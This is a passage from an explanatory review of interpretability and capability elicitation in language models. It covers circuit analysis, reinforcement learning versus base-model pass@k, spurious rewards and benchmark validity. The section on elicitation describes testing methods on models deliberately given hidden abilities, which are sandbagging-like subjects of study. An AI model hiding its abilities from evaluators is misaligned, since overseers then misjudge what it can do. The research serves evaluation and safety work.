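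The training games matter too. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of the 2024 paper, a network trained on championship games sometimes accepts a next move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid. The network trained on random games does not have these problems. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and have a board that can be decoded almost perfectly, while mostly memorising patterns. In Li and colleagues' measurements, though, the championship network was clearly worse on both measures. Its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe got 9% of squares wrong.

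### One network, several explanations

To describe the algorithm a network uses, beyond showing that its predictions depend on a represented board, researchers usually look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. They then interpret what the circuit's neurons compute. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this leads to a single answer by training networks small enough to check every candidate.

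Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute this. For instance, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or we can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". They tested two candidate algorithms by replacing the activations of some neurons with those from a different input and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several different places in the network. Many different circuits also reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

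This is underdetermination inside a network, and it persists even though the tests include interventions. More varied interventions can sometimes remove it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we delete just one of the nodes, the output still equals X, so each node alone looks like a complete circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But if we set A to 0 when X is 1 and leave B in place, the output stays at 1, whereas it would have changed to 0 if A had been the whole mechanism.

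Networks with the same behaviour can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that identify with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. In each, it looked for the smallest group of units that could transfer the answer from one input to another at least 90% of the time. The group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

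It is less clear how serious the problem is in large language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In that case, only the location of the mechanism is ambiguous, and a description of what it does could still be right. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

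Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. It might be enough for it to predict the network's behaviour or let people control it. By that standard, the edits to Othello-GPT's board succeed whichever algorithm computes the legal moves. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because deleting one circuit may leave another that produces the same behaviour.

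## Finding out what a language model can do by prompting and training it

Circuit analysis starts with behaviour that researchers have already observed, but many practical questions are about behaviour nobody has seen yet, such as whether a language model could help with a cyberattack. To find out, evaluators prompt the model in different ways, sample many answers, give it tools or train it further. Researchers call this elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a team that let models use tools and reason in writing, which improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

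Elicitation means inferring a model's abilities from its performance, and the inference can be wrong whether the model succeeds or fails. A model that succeeds after a little training may have learned the skill from that training, while one that fails may have an ability that the method was too weak to bring out. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that, before any training, a model with a latent ability can look exactly like a model without it.

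### Already there or taught

If an ability is already there, a small amount of training should be enough to bring it out. Donoway and colleagues measure that amount in bits. They record the model's loss on each example just before the model trains on it. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a coin-toss guess at a yes-or-no question costs one bit. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples and add up the differences:

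$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{final}}\right).$$

Suppose we train a model on 1,000 yes-or-no questions and its final loss is 0.1 bits per question. If it guesses on the first ten questions and performs at its final level from then on, the excess description length (EDL) is 9 bits. If its loss falls steadily over all 1,000 questions, the EDL is about 450 bits. An EDL as low as 9 bits suggests that during training the model mostly learned which of its existing skills to use.

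*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and finds that teaching an ability takes orders of magnitude more information than eliciting one. A few bits from a single example were sometimes enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, which is too little to store much science or arithmetic.

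Still, fast learning doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. One example can be enough to teach a simple rule, such as answering every question in reverse. Part of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, since a model that works out the right answer but writes it in the wrong form gets no credit. Donoway and colleagues distinguish this kind of learning, which happens early in training, from gaining an ability.

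Another control is to give the same training to a weaker or untrained model. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill. If only the stronger model improves, it must have had some advantage beforehand, but it may only have been better at learning the task, not already able to do it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two saved copies of the language model OLMo from different stages of its training. Both initially solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but after identical further training, the best run from one copy solved 8.5% and the best run from the other solved 55%.

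Researchers can also check whether the improvement transfers to tasks outside the training. If a few algebra examples also improve a model's geometry, they probably brought out something it could already do. But a newly taught general skill would transfer too, so transfer is weaker evidence than the other two controls provide. All three controls help estimate how much of a success came from the training, much as random tags and untrained networks show how much a probe can achieve on its own.

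### One right answer in 256

The main dispute over latent ability is whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers adds reasoning ability or makes existing ability more reliable. In this method, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. The method has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming.

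Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models, which had not had this training, with versions that had. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

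A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a pass@k of about 92% at k = 256, and blind guessing among four options gives about 99% at k = 16. A high pass@k can therefore reflect either a real but unreliable ability or no ability.

Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one try from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries steadily fell.

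*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps explain how both can happen. Model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each try. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one try, but with eight tries A scores 99.6% and B still scores 50%. Reinforcement learning seems to make a model less like A and more like B.

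Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base models and was limited by them. On a hard competition test, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions fairly high probabilities, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised the score at every k.

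Dragoi and colleagues object that lucky guesses inflate pass@k when k is large. On one of their tests, the answers took only 30 different values, and the base model scored 100% with 8,192 tries. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. In one benchmark of school mathematics, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. So guessing is unlikely to explain their main result.

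Dragoi and colleagues instead propose counting only the problems that a model solves with at least a chosen success rate. They compared a base model with a version trained by GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The test problems were unlike those in the GRPO training.

| Required success rate | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.9% of problems | 22.7% of problems |
| 80% | 1.1% of problems | 12.0% of problems |

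The trained model does better on this measure, but that hardly contradicts Yue and colleagues, who agree that training makes models more reliable. Which measure is better depends on how the model will be used. A success rate of 1% is valuable if a compiler or proof checker can pick out a correct answer from 256 attempts, but nearly useless if nobody can tell which answers are correct.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems a base model could solve but its trained version cannot, as well as the final score.

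### Training with random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, it might work even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Most of the improvement from normal training is therefore poor evidence that the training taught the model mathematics.

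The improvement may not show mathematical ability either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Qwen but did little for Llama or made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a small gain for Qwen on a different benchmark, LiveMathBench. Qwen improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so it may only have learned to present its answers properly.

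Shao and colleagues have another explanation. GRPO limits how far each update can change the model, and they argue that this limit happens to strengthen behaviour that is already common. Qwen often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and the share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the importance of memorisation and compares the effect to that of methods that only make a model more confident. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because these studies used different prompts, settings and models.

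Mao and colleagues provide better evidence that random rewards can bring out real ability. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random strings of text and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. One copy of OLMo started with 20.5% accuracy on real problems, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

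The training text contained no maths problem and the rewards contained no correct answers, so the model must have had most of this ability already. Mao and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the best of 32 runs, but that choice supplies at most five bits of information, far too little to teach arithmetic. The best runs are not typical, though. In a related experiment, the average gain across 16 runs was 4.5 percentage points and the largest was 66.5. A single failed run with random rewards would therefore be very weak evidence of what a model can do.

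### Abilities that the base model never showed

Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success to learn from. GRPO gives each sampled answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then compares it with the other answers to the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely. If every answer is wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 1% and eight answers per problem, this happens 92% of the time.

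In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on a 2010 puzzle game, in which a program has to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A base model with four billion parameters failed all 128 tries at each of 100 test problems, so we can be fairly confident that its average success rate was below one in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model kept failing more than 99% of the time for about 450 more steps, then rapidly improved until it could solve the whole test set.

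Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, an earlier project that used prolonged reinforcement learning and reported new abilities on letter puzzles that the base model was bad at.

A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited tries the base model would eventually have written the right program for the robot puzzles. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually find a correct solution. The claim that the base model could already solve the puzzles is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of tries, and for any practical number, the skill was new.

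It was also quite narrow. On a different set of tasks, simulations of bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could often handle harder versions or combinations of familiar problems but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports worse results for combinations. Models that had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that required both.

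Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so they knew what the models had seen. On problems of that size, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided the training problems were slightly too hard for the base model but not beyond its reach. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming problems, which base models have usually seen in large numbers, so they were less likely to find new abilities. But this doesn't explain why pass@k fell below the base model's score.

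The success of reinforcement learning also depended on prior exposure. When Zhang and colleagues presented the same arithmetic in a less familiar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning succeeded if 1% of the original training data had used that setting, but failed if at most 0.1% had.

Other researchers have studied whether reinforcement learning can combine skills that a model already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that it could, and that the trained model kept its lead even at 512 tries. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it could only if the model had already seen some examples of combined skills.

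An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests why they disagree. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit (9 becomes 2). All three could perform each operation almost perfectly. Qu then used reinforcement learning to train them on problems that required both. The table shows their success rates on a single try, before and after this training.

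| Model | Operations taught separately | Separately, plus 100 combined examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% |

Before the reinforcement learning, Gemma could solve six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those rare, lucky successes were apparently enough for it to start learning without combined examples. It had solved none of the held-out problems, even with 64 tries at each, so the usual test gave no sign that it could learn the task.

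A stronger model can also provide the first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 tries. In each of three rounds, they trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher probably supplied some of the new reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

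Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time and left open whether more training would change it. Their finding is well supported for those methods and for the models they tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters. But the later experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce abilities that a base model would practically never display, as long as the model gets some early success or partial credit. Yue and colleagues' results therefore do not establish a limit on what newer models can learn.

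### When elicitation fails

A failed attempt to elicit a behaviour shows that one method, with a certain amount of effort, did not produce it. Sun and colleagues' base model would have failed almost any ordinary evaluation, yet a different reward scheme led to a perfect score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that elicitation can always be improved further, so there is no clear point at which to stop. It suggests making about as much effort as a motivated attacker would, but calls the right amount an open question.

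We can better interpret a failure to find an ability if we know how often the method works when the ability is present. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on models they knew had hidden abilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability, but steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the best-hidden ability. Combining methods seemed to help, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

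Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and our method reveals such abilities 90% of the time and never produces a false success. If the method fails, the chance that the model has the ability drops to about 9%. If the method reveals such abilities only half the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 33%.

Tests on known abilities may make an elicitation method look better than it is. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (2024) warns that abilities researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to bring out than those that arise naturally. A model may also never try the right behaviour by itself, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to reward.

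Testing the parts of a skill separately can wrongly suggest that a model can't do the whole task. Qu also trained models that saw the second operation only in combined examples. After 300 of these examples, the models could solve some complete problems that required the operation, but they almost always failed when asked to perform it alone.

Fine-tuning is often the best way to find an ability, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model already had it. This may not matter much for safety. If an attacker can make a model dangerous by training it on 20 examples, the amount of training needed matters more than whether the examples created the ability or only elicited it. The distinction matters more when a developer wants to know what a released model might do without further training.

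### From a benchmark score to a general ability

Even reliable success on a benchmark shows only that a model can do the tasks in it, but people usually want to know about something broader, such as "mathematical reasoning". Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports claims about the quality a test is supposed to measure.

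In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it doesn't show whether newer benchmarks are better.

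Unrepresentative questions can make a score misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score would not show how well a model handles larger numbers. A low score can also be misleading, since a model may fail only because it didn't answer in the required format. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a particular format. Bean and colleagues suggest testing side skills such as formatting separately and allowing retries.

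*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends comparing scores across benchmarks. Different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another, which psychologists call convergent validity, and agree less with tests of other abilities, which they call discriminant validity. In the simplest statistical model, each score is a multiple of one underlying ability plus unrelated error. If two mathematics tests correlate with that ability at 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

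A correlation of 0.72 would not be enough, though. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a mathematics test might correlate just as strongly with a history test. Both tests would then mostly reflect general differences between the models, and neither would be good evidence of a specific mathematical ability.

Some tests work for people because human abilities tend to go together. A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the same was true of seven language models, using 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but even after a correct definition, they often failed to classify examples of the concept, produce new ones or edit them.

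These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones. The failures show that a correct definition was weak evidence that these models could use a concept, so an evaluator should test use directly, for example by asking a model which of several poems are haiku. The failures don't prove that the models lacked the ability to apply the concepts, since they might have succeeded with better prompting or more time to reason.
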